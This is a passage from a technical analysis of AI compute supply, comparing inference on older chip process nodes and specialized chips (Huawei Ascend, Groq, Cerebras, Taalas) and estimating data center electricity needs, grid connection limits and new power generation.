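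The growth rates are uncertain too. Compute grew only 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, below the 3.4x the model assumes. Growth in demand may also be slowing. *The Quadrillion-Token Era Has Arrived*, a post by manishklach on a personal website, gives Google's monthly total as 480 trillion tokens in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a year later. That is an increase of 6.7x, compared with almost 50x the year before. The totals mix small and large models, and part of the growth comes from falling prices, so they don't measure demand for a fixed model at a fixed price.

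The present level of demand matters more than these growth rates. With 25,000 input tokens, supply is between 1.5 and 30 times the estimated demand. If demand grows 10x a year and supply 3.4x, demand catches up after about five months at the low end of that range and three years at the high end. If demand grows 6.7x a year and supply 2.6x, it catches up less than six months later in either case.

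## Inference on older process nodes and specialized chips

If demand for tokens outgrows the supply from HBM chips made on TSMC's newest lines, AI companies could turn to chips from the many 7 nm lines still running, or to the inference chips without HBM that several companies sell. How much research labor these chips could add depends on the work they do per wafer, per watt and per gigabyte of memory.

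### What an older node costs

An older process fits fewer transistors on a die. TSMC's N3P, the 3 nm version that Nvidia uses for Rubin, packs about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. The densest process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, packs 113 million. For the same design, a SMIC die of the same size would therefore have about half as many arithmetic units.

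Each operation also takes more energy on an older node, because older transistors need more charge and usually a higher voltage to switch. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, uses TSMC's 7 nm process and does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 400 watts. The H100 uses a process from TSMC's 5 nm family and does 989 trillion at 700 watts. The A100 therefore uses 1.8 times as much energy per operation, though part of the difference comes from the H100's better design.

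A model can be served on many chips at once (DeepSeek has used groups of 160 GPUs), but spreading it over more chips slows it down. By Dylan Patel's rough figures, data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. If each chip does half as much work, the same job needs twice as many chips, so more data has to cross the slow links and the arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data.

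The 7 nm node is attractive because chipmakers can produce it without EUV machines, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light instead. This light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers and can't print lines much closer than 80 nanometers apart in one exposure. To get lines 40 nanometers apart, chipmakers can split the pattern between two masks and print half the lines in the gaps between the others. Another method coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two finer lines in its place. Engineers call these techniques multipatterning and can repeat them to make even finer patterns.

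Every extra round adds processing steps and another chance of misalignment, which lowers yields and slows production. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished AI processor for Huawei, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC.

### The case for reusing 7 nm lines

In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel argued for making AI chips in older fabs. The A100 does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and he said Nvidia's B100, released about four years later, does a little over 1,000 trillion. That is only a 3x improvement, and part of it comes from better design that engineers could also apply at 7 nm. He guessed that TSMC could make about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, similar to its 3 nm output. He thought the old lines might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of chips, even if each older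 wafer provided half as much computing power.

Dylan Patel agreed that companies might eventually do this if they needed computing power badly enough, but he thought the comparison was misleading. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, Hopper (the H100's generation) for 8-bit numbers and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, so comparing them all at 16 bits understates the progress. He also argued that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to the output of a whole system. He said Blackwell outperforms Hopper by about 20x when running DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second for each user, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

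### What the 20x gap measures

Hopper and Blackwell are both made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, as Dylan Patel acknowledged. Transistor density therefore explains almost none of the 20x gap between them, which comes from chip design, memory, networking and software. Blackwell also joins two large dies while Hopper has one, so the gap per unit of silicon is closer to 10x.

Networking probably accounts for much of what remains. Nvidia sells nearly the same Blackwell processor in groups of eight, as the B200, and in racks of 72 with fast links between all of them, as the GB200 NVL72. SemiAnalysis found that each GPU in the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens when running DeepSeek R1 at 125 tokens a second per user. In its tests of Kimi K2.5, the rack's network raised peak output from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens a second per GPU, or 3.1x. Dividing 10x by these factors leaves roughly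 2x to 3x for better memory, arithmetic and software. This breakdown is rough because the tests used different models and speeds.

Software can matter as much as the network. Epoch AI cites a test in which a Blackwell rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

The gap also depends heavily on how fast each user's text has to appear. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, report that a rack of Nvidia's GB300s beats H100s by 20x at 40 tokens a second per user and by 100x at 120. High speeds require small batches and fast links, which favor the newer system. They also reduce total output on any hardware. In another SemiAnalysis test, going from 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut a GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

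Nvidia advertises the upper end of these results, claiming up to 50 times more output per megawatt for the GB300 than for Hopper, and a 35 times lower cost per token. A forum summary on SemiWiki gives the range in tokens per dollar as 9.7x to 65x, depending on speed. Research agents can often run slowly, so the low end is more relevant to them.

Engineers could bring some of Blackwell's advantages to a new 7 nm chip, including arithmetic units for 4-bit numbers, large rack networks, packages with several dies and better software. They couldn't match the density or energy savings of 3 nm, and Dylan Patel says some of Rubin's features would be impossible on 7 nm. With half the density, about twice the energy per operation and some extra communication, a new 7 nm chip might do a quarter to half as much work as a 3 nm chip with the same silicon area, which is far more than a twentieth. This range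 is a judgment rather than a measurement.

Memory is the bigger problem because each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in a 7 nm processor is unavailable for a 3 nm processor. As long as HBM supply limits production, making more 7 nm processors that use HBM would lower total output. Older fabs can increase output only if their chips use a different kind of memory.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

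The Chinese company Huawei already makes AI chips without TSMC's newest processes or foreign HBM, which US export controls keep it from getting. It depends mainly on SMIC and on whatever memory it can find. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
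| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. The Ascend 950 performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the rate of an H100. The split by memory source is uncertain, especially the smuggling estimate, which Epoch AI bases on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

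Low yields have already changed Huawei's designs. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, 35% of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with 18% of 665-square-millimeter dies, so about twice as much of each wafer would become working silicon with the smaller dies.

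Even with such yields, SMIC has enough wafers. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, so a 35% yield gives around 50 working dies, enough for 25 two-die chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would need about 43,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, so Huawei would need about 6% of the year's output. Tom's Hardware points out that phone chips and other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, compete for the same production lines. Huawei could still use many more wafers if it had enough memory.

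Chinese HBM output is growing quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating long answers, its share would be 3.2%. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than Nvidia's 2026 output.

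Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors across 16 racks, and the SuperPoD it plans to ship in late 2026 links up to 8,192. On paper, a full SuperPoD can do as much arithmetic as about 4,100 H100s. But distant chips in a SuperPoD share narrower connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows real work. The extra switches and optical modules also use more power and fail more often than the short copper cables in an Nvidia rack.

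The price penalty for using Huawei's 950DT instead of Nvidia's B300 depends on the task. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, or roughly $40,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $17,000 per H100-equivalent for the B300. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, although Huawei's less mature software probably uses less of the available bandwidth.

Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend chips from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes that stacked 5 nm-class layers will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Stacking increases the computing power in a package but doesn't give more transistors per wafer, because each layer needs its own silicon. It therefore helps more with communication delays than with a shortage of wafers.

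### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

Specialized inference chips can avoid HBM by storing the model on the processor. Most use SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the arithmetic units. The table compares these chips' speeds on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using figures from Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026).

| Chip | Process | Where it stores the model | Tokens a second for one user | Who measured it |
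|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | TSMC, 5 nm family | HBM | 594 | Taalas, a competitor |
| Groq, first chip | 14 nm | SRAM | 600 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC 5 nm | SRAM | About 2,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC 6 nm | Fixed circuits | 17,000 | Taalas |

The Groq result from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows that a chip made on an old process can match a Blackwell GPU's speed for a single user. But the GPU can serve hundreds of users at once, and single-user speed doesn't measure total output.

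Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its staff. 3DTested (2026) reports that Samsung makes the resulting chip, the Groq 3, on a 4 nm process, and that Nvidia planned to ship it in the third quarter of 2026. The chip uses neither HBM nor TSMC wafers, although Samsung's 4 nm lines need EUV machines.

Each Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and can read it at 150 terabytes a second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which it reads at 22 terabytes a second. A rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes, so the parameters alone of a trillion-parameter model, at half a byte each, would fill about four racks. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) says limited memory made large installations of Groq's earlier chip too inefficient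 in tokens per watt.

Nvidia's solution is to pair the new chips with GPUs. According to Counterpoint Research, Rubin GPUs still process the prompt and look up earlier text, while the Groq chips speed up other parts of decode. If the Groq chips held all the weights, they would free HBM for more KV caches, as high-bandwidth flash would, and raise the output of the earlier example chip by about half. Nvidia projects that the pairing will allow ten times more revenue per watt, but this assumes that customers will pay premium prices for fast tokens.

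Cerebras, a US company, uses a whole wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, and it draws 25 kilowatts. The wafer has 970,000 small cores and needs only 900,000 of them, so it can tolerate some defects. Xie and colleagues say nearly every wafer ends up in a working server. They estimate that the parts for one system cost about $450,000, of which the wafer is about $20,000. Much of the rest goes to custom power delivery, cooling and masks.

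The main limits are memory capacity and the wafer's slow outside connection, which carries 150 gigabytes a second. Cerebras has to split a large model's layers across several wafers and pass data between them. As of May 2026, the largest model it offered for production use had 120 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek V4 with long texts could take 24 Cerebras systems, and that the same money would buy five GB300 racks. Those racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM, compared with about one terabyte of SRAM on the wafers. The Cerebras systems would give each user faster answers, but the GPUs could work on far more research tasks at once.

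OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, this would take at most 30,000 wafers, which is few compared with the 1.1 million or more that TSMC makes at 3 nm each year. But the Cerebras wafers come from TSMC's 5 nm lines, so they still compete with other leading-edge chips for production capacity.

Cerebras could lose little by going back to an older process, because decode depends mainly on memory. Its 7 nm wafer had 40 gigabytes of SRAM, only 9% less than the 5 nm version, and SRAM cells don't shrink at all between 5 nm and the most common version of 3 nm. The 5 nm wafer has about 50% more logic transistors, so the 7 nm wafer could do much less arithmetic. Old fabs therefore suit SRAM chips better than they suit GPUs, but SRAM's limited capacity would still make it a poor fit for long texts.

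### Chips with fixed weights

Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds a model's weights directly into a chip's circuits, so its HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that one transistor can store four bits of a weight and do the related multiplication. Ordinary SRAM on the same die holds the KV cache and any small adjustments to the model. To make a chip for a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers. The company says it takes two months to go from receiving the weights to having a working card.

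The HC1 needs no HBM or advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it on a 6 nm process that uses EUV for only a few layers. The die measures 815 square millimeters, and the card draws about 200 watts. Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the system costs one-twentieth as much to build as competing systems and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas ran the HC1 tests itself, though a public demonstration confirms that the chip is extremely fast. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, wrote that it was so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot.

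The advantage in total output is probably much smaller than it appears in the table. A B200 can read memory at 8 terabytes a second. If it served 256 users at once, each with about 0.1 GB of KV cache, the bandwidth formula and a realistic efficiency of 30% would give about 18,000 tokens a second, about the same as one HC1. The HC1 would still use roughly a fifth of the power and no HBM, but it wouldn't produce 29 times as many tokens.

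Quality and model size are further limits. Bajic acknowledges that storing most weights in three bits made the model somewhat worse, and he says the next generation will use four. That generation should hold 20 billion parameters per chip, up from 8 billion, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 80 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated figure of 12,000 tokens a second per user for the older DeepSeek R1, at 7.6 cents per million tokens.

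Fixed weights also make the chips obsolete quickly. A lab that replaces its research model every year would need new chips each time, whereas it can load new models onto a GPU for five years or more. Fixed-weight chips are best suited to tasks for which an older model is good enough, such as routine coding or searching papers. In August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas and combine its technology with AMD's GPUs (AMD, 2026), which suggests that fixed-weight chips will support general-purpose processors rather than replace them.

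### Cheaper memory for reading prompts

Because prefill needs little memory bandwidth, a chip that only processes prompts can use ordinary DRAM or graphics memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for this. It has 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT, which has the same processor dies. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and Epoch AI thinks US labs may already be using it for prompts. Neither chip needs HBM, and Huawei's also avoids TSMC's 5 nm family, which the RTX Pro 6000 still needs.

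Moving prefill to such chips would let HBM processors spend all their time on decode. Emberson and Sevilla's estimates of the gain from speculative decoding imply that prefill takes about 25–45% of a GPU's time, so removing it would raise the output of existing HBM chips by roughly 1.3x to 1.8x. Agents that reuse their caches need less prefill, so they would gain less. This improvement can happen only once, since the GPUs would then have no prefill left to move.

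### How much older fabs could add

A rough estimate can start from Dwarkesh Patel's guess of 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and assume that each wafer yields 40 usable dies as capable as an A100. With 8-bit numbers, each die would do 624 trillion operations a second, or 0.32 H100-equivalents. It would draw 400 watts, or about 800 watts including its share of the data center's other power use.

| AI's share of 7 nm wafers | H100-equivalents a year | Data center power |
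|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 6 GW |
| 50% | 11 million | 29 GW |
| 100% | 23 million | 58 GW |

Using every wafer would take 58 gigawatts, which is consistent with Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of 50 to 100. But each gigawatt would support only about 390,000 H100-equivalents, compared with around 900,000 with B300s. Other customers also depend on these production lines, so the 10% and 50% rows are more realistic than the last one.

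Electricity prices wouldn't rule out inference on older process nodes. Each H100-equivalent would need about 1.4 kilowatts more than on a B300, and that extra power would cost about $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dylan Patel says AI labs have rented H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour when they cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. The difference is nearly $9,000 a year, so buyers short of computing power could afford a less efficient chip. Finding the extra gigawatts of power would be harder than paying for the electricity.

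Memory would limit the 50% case before wafers did. At 64 gigabytes each, the 36 million chips produced per year would need 2.3 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, as much as 380 million phones with 6 gigabytes apiece. The 10% case would need a fifth of that. Without HBM, these chips would mostly be useful for processing prompts (prefill), so AI companies could use only as many as that work required.

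A new design would take around two years to reach volume production, and by then its contribution would be smaller relative to total AI compute sales. If those sales grow 2.5x in 2026 and then double each year, they will reach about 143 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The 10% and 50% cases would add 2% and 8% to that.

Fixed-weight chips could do better if the Taalas simulation is right and the next generation can also use an older process. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1 needs about 35 cards, so one wafer could supply roughly one copy of the model. Using 10% of the 7 nm wafers would give about 200,000 copies a year, which together would produce 2.5 billion tokens a second and draw under 2 gigawatts. That output is about an eighth of Emberson and Sevilla's estimate for 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs with 8,000-token prompts. It could be higher if the cards worked on several requests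 at once. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the fixed-weight estimate depends on the vendor's simulation of a chip that nobody outside the company has tested.

As at 3 nm, taking over existing lines is a one-time gain, and further growth requires new fabs. SMIC is adding capacity. The SemiAnalysis forecast of 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 would mean growth of about a third in a year, though most of those chips will stay in China.

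Outside China, new 7 nm fabs make little sense while cleanrooms are scarce, because a 3 nm line in the same building would produce chips that do two to four times as much work. That would change if EUV machines became the limit on chip production, which Dylan Patel expects around 2028 or later. ASML makes hundreds of DUV machines a year, so chipmakers could then use them to add 7 nm capacity as fast as they could build cleanrooms, if they also had enough memory and electricity for the less efficient chips.

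## Electricity demand and connection to the grid

In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI data centers to run short of electricity before they ran short of chips. Chips account for only about 40% of the power an AI data center draws, so a new site needs far more power than the total rating of its chips.

### From the chip to the power station

Epoch AI estimates the overhead at each level of a data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, because it also contains CPUs and the links between chips. Switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it by another 1.4:

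1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

The table applies these factors to Nvidia's B300 and adds the spare generating capacity that grid operators keep.

| Level | Power for each B300 |
|---|---|
| GPU | 1,400 W |
| Server | 2,140 W |
| All IT equipment | 2,440 W |
| Whole site | 3,420 W |
| Power plants, with a 20% reserve | 4,100 W |

One gigawatt of IT capacity would therefore run about 410,000 B300s, or 1 million H100-equivalents. A site that draws one gigawatt in total would run about 730,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier estimate of 900,000 assumed that a site draws only twice as much power as its chips.

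The factor for cooling and losses is uncertain. Patel puts it at 1.2 to 1.3. Epoch AI's figure for a site at maximum load is 1.4, the average of two estimates, 1.44 for large data centers in general and 1.35 for AI sites.

The reserve margin is the generating capacity that grid operators keep above expected peak demand, in case plants break down or the weather is extreme. Patel says PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, aims for roughly 20%. At that margin, one gigawatt of IT capacity needs a grid connection of 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts and about 1.4 to 1.7 gigawatts of power plants. If chipmakers reached Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts of new chips a year, the world would have to add 290 to 340 gigawatts of power plants annually.

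These are maximum ratings, and actual use is lower. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, thinks average GPU utilization is closer to 70% even in training, and that servers rarely stay near their rated power. Lower use reduces the electricity bill, but the grid connection still has to cover the site's peak demand.

### Computation per watt

More efficient chips do more computation with the same power supply. If the power available to AI grows 1.5x a year and each year's new chips do 1.3x as much computation per watt as the previous year's, computing capacity will eventually grow 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 2x a year.

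Epoch AI found in 2024 that the peak arithmetic per watt of GPUs used for training had risen 1.28x a year since 2010. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4x a year for the best chips, and its *AI energy use* still gave about the same rate in September 2026. If AI compute sales kept growing 2.5x a year, the power needed by each year's new chips would grow 1.8x a year at the higher rate of efficiency growth and almost 2x at the lower one.

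Nvidia's recent chips have improved more slowly in 8-bit arithmetic. The B300 needs only a fifth less power per H100-equivalent than the H100 did about three years earlier, a gain in computation per watt of 1.08x a year. By Epoch AI's agentic measure, however, a GB300 does eight times as much work as an H200 at about twice the power, or about four times as much work per watt.

Better software and models save far more energy than better chips do. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Meanwhile, users have moved to reasoning, video and agentic tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

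### Measured and forecast demand

The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That is an average of 55 gigawatts. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50%.

The 50% figure looks low next to Epoch AI's estimate that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Better chips explain only a small part of the difference. Timing probably explains more, because the IEA measures electricity use over a whole year, while Epoch AI compares the stock at the end of each year and counts chips that owners hadn't yet installed. Some AI chips also run in data centers that the IEA may not class as AI-focused.

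The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the outlook puts current capacity at 120 gigawatts and projects another 120 gigawatts by 2030, about 75% of it for AI. The agency tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years, and it should reach about 50 when developers finish the sites.

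The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization for the power industry, worked with Epoch AI on a forecast for the United States. They based it on chip deliveries, technology companies' capital spending and data center plans.

| Forecast | Date | AI capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, United States | August 2025 | Over 50 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, world | August 2025 | Over 100 GW |
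| Epoch AI, United States, if trends continue | July 2026 | Up to 100 GW |
| IEA, world | November 2026 | About 90 GW more than in 2026 |

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) started from an estimated 5 gigawatts of US AI capacity, which now looks too low. Epoch AI later calculated that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. If half of those chips were in the United States, as *Scaling Intelligence* assumed, US capacity would be 15 gigawatts. It would then need to grow only 1.27x a year to reach 50 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or 1.46x a year to reach 100. The higher figure comes from Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

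The IEA is more cautious. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow 1.25x a year. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook". Because this forecast of electricity use already includes a chip shortage, it doesn't show how much power the grid could supply or whether power would run out before chips.

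The next table converts growth in power into growth in compute.

| Annual growth in power for AI | Compute, at 1.28x per watt | Compute, at 1.4x per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (IEA forecast) | 1.6x | 1.75x |
| 1.5x (about 100 GW in the US by 2030) | 1.9x | 2.1x |
| 1.8x | 2.3x | 2.5x |

### How a data center gets connected

A developer first applies to the local utility, stating the site, the maximum load and the date it wants power. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load, including on very hot days and after the sudden loss of a line or power station. If any equipment would overload, their study lists the necessary upgrades and their cost.

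The utility then builds the upgrades, which may include new lines and a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers usually build these transformers to order, so a late delivery can delay a site that is otherwise ready. After the utility energizes the connection, the operator raises the load in stages as it installs servers.

New transmission lines are usually the slowest part of connecting a data center to the grid. TechRadar reports that renewable power projects take one to five years, while transmission can take three to five times as long. A data center that needs only a local substation can therefore connect much sooner than one that needs a new long-distance line.

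The shortage is more local than national. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that US electricity use will grow by close to 2% in 2026. That is only about 10 gigawatts of average demand, and part of it comes from air conditioning and industry. But a single AI site can strain a local utility. EPRI notes that xAI's first training cluster in Memphis drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, and since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months.

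AI research labor can avoid some of this strain. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and these are hard to divide between distant sites. Inference is easier to spread out because each site can run its own copies of a model. A company could therefore run AI researchers wherever a utility has 50 or 100 megawatts to spare.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in connection queues worldwide, about twice the capacity of all US power plants. This total is a poor measure of demand from data centers because it includes renewable energy and storage projects. Developers may also apply in several places for a single data center, and they often request a larger connection than they need at first. When a developer withdraws an application, engineers may have to redo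 the studies for projects behind it in the queue.

In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data center capacity far exceeds the peak demand that the grids can support. The IEA doesn't expect developers to build all of it. A utility that prepares for every request could leave other customers paying for unused lines, but waiting for proof that a data center will be built will delay the projects that do go ahead.

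Texas tried to discourage speculative requests with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. Developers seeking 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

Unreliable forecasts can also raise prices. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts of future demand rather than the data centers already running. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices, and prices there rose much less despite heavy demand from data centers. Higher bills strengthen local opposition to new sites, which can slow construction.

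### Flexible demand

Utilities build the grid to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data center that cuts its use in those hours can connect without adding to the peak. Some utilities offer non-firm connections, which give customers power sooner if they accept cuts when the grid is short of power. The IEA estimates that such connections and better grid technology could bring up to 1,600 gigawatts of the stalled projects online sooner.

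Ostrovsky says the US grid could spare 76 gigawatts if data centers reduced their annual energy use by 0.25%. The estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Tyler Norris and colleagues. They took past hourly demand in 22 regional power systems and added a constant new load to every hour. They assumed each system could meet demand up to its past seasonal peaks, and calculated how much of the new load would have to switch off whenever total demand exceeded those peaks. They then raised the new load until the cuts reached the chosen limit, in this case 0.25%.

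Suppose a grid has a peak of 100 gigawatts and demand exceeds 90 gigawatts in only 50 hours a year. New data centers drawing 10 gigawatts could run at full power in all the other hours without pushing demand above that peak. If they have to cut their use by an average of 4 gigawatts during those 50 hours, they lose 200 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use in a year, or 0.23%.

A loss of 0.25% equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Norris and colleagues estimate that the spare capacity rises to 98 gigawatts with cuts of 0.5% and 126 gigawatts with cuts of 1%, so it grows more slowly than the cuts. Their estimate covers generation but not the limits of power lines within each region, so the grid may be unable to deliver some of the 76 gigawatts to a new site.

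Operators can cut their electricity use by pausing work, slowing the chips or moving jobs to another region. This is hard for training runs that use a whole site at once and for services with customers waiting. AI researchers working on long tasks could pause more easily, and losing 22 hours a year would barely reduce their output.

Batteries would let the chips keep running during power cuts. Norris and colleagues found that cuts would last 1.7 hours on average at the 0.25% limit, which is short enough for ordinary grid batteries to cover. The IEA thinks data centers worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. If all of them were in the United States, they could cover about a quarter to a third of the 76 gigawatts. Data centers will need many of these batteries anyway, because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of its rated maximum within a second.

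### Patel's 200 gigawatts

Patel thinks batteries and peaker plants, which run for only a small part of the year, could free 20% of the US grid for data centers. He puts the grid at about one terawatt, so 20% would be about 200 gigawatts. He acknowledges that regulation would be difficult.

Norris and colleagues put 76 gigawatts at 10% of the US grid's peak demand, which implies a peak of about 760 gigawatts. Twenty percent of that peak is about 150 gigawatts. The United States has around 1,200 gigawatts of power plants, but this total includes wind and solar farms that can't run on demand.

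Patel also says peak demand is only 10–20% above the average. US plants produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the peak is closer to 60% above it. The larger gap helps his case because it leaves more idle capacity. But another 200 gigawatts of constant demand would raise the average to 677 gigawatts, or 89% of the current peak. Power plants would have little time for maintenance, and many that now run only in busy seasons would have to run nearly all year. Freeing 200 gigawatts would therefore take many new plants as well as batteries. The Duke estimates of 76 to 126 gigawatts are a safer guide to what the existing grid could spare.

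Freeing even 200 gigawatts of capacity would be a one-time gain, while Patel's ceiling on chip production is 200 gigawatts a year. Including cooling and losses, one year's chips at that ceiling would need 240 to 280 gigawatts, more than all the capacity he hopes to free.

Patel's estimate of 20 gigawatts of new US IT capacity in 2026 implies about 26 gigawatts of new connections. If annual additions stayed at that level, 76 gigawatts of spare capacity would last almost three years and 200 gigawatts nearly eight. If additions grew 1.8x a year, the rate needed to reach Patel's ceiling, 76 gigawatts would last about two years and 200 gigawatts a little over three.

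## New power plants and on-site generation

Once data centers have used up the grid's spare capacity, AI can grow only as fast as companies add power plants. Patel expects about half of the capacity added for data centers toward the end of the decade to be behind the meter, meaning generated on site. This power almost always costs more than grid power, but developers don't have to wait for a grid connection.

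### What could supply data centers

Most new electricity supply in the United States before 2030 will probably come from natural gas. A combined-cycle plant burns gas to spin one turbine, then uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another. It gets the most electricity from each unit of gas, but it is large and takes years to build. Smaller turbines, some adapted from aircraft engines, usually skip the steam stage, so they can start operating sooner but burn more gas for the same amount of electricity. Reciprocating engines use pistons, as truck and ship engines do. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

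Solar panels need batteries to run a data center at night. Masdar, a state-owned energy company in Abu Dhabi, is building 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a constant gigawatt. The project will cost around $6 billion, or about $6,000 per kilowatt of steady supply, but the plant needs no fuel.

Nuclear power will add little by 2030. The three US projects to restart closed reactors, at Palisades, Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold, total about 2.2 gigawatts. The newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly $15,000 a kilowatt and took over a decade to build. Technology companies also buy power from running reactors, but these deals only move existing power from one customer to another. Epoch AI gives the example of Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a plant in Pennsylvania.

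BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts 26 makers of gas turbines and expects their combined manufacturing capacity to grow from about 67 gigawatts a year to 102 by 2030. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold 66% of current capacity. The table counts all of these three companies' output as combined-cycle turbines, although they also make smaller ones. The figures for engines, solar and nuclear power are rough estimates, and the AI shares are judgments.

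| Source | Manufacturing capacity per year | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt | Share likely to reach AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbines | 44 GW, rising to 71 GW in 2030 | 3–5 years or more | From $1,500 | 25–40% |
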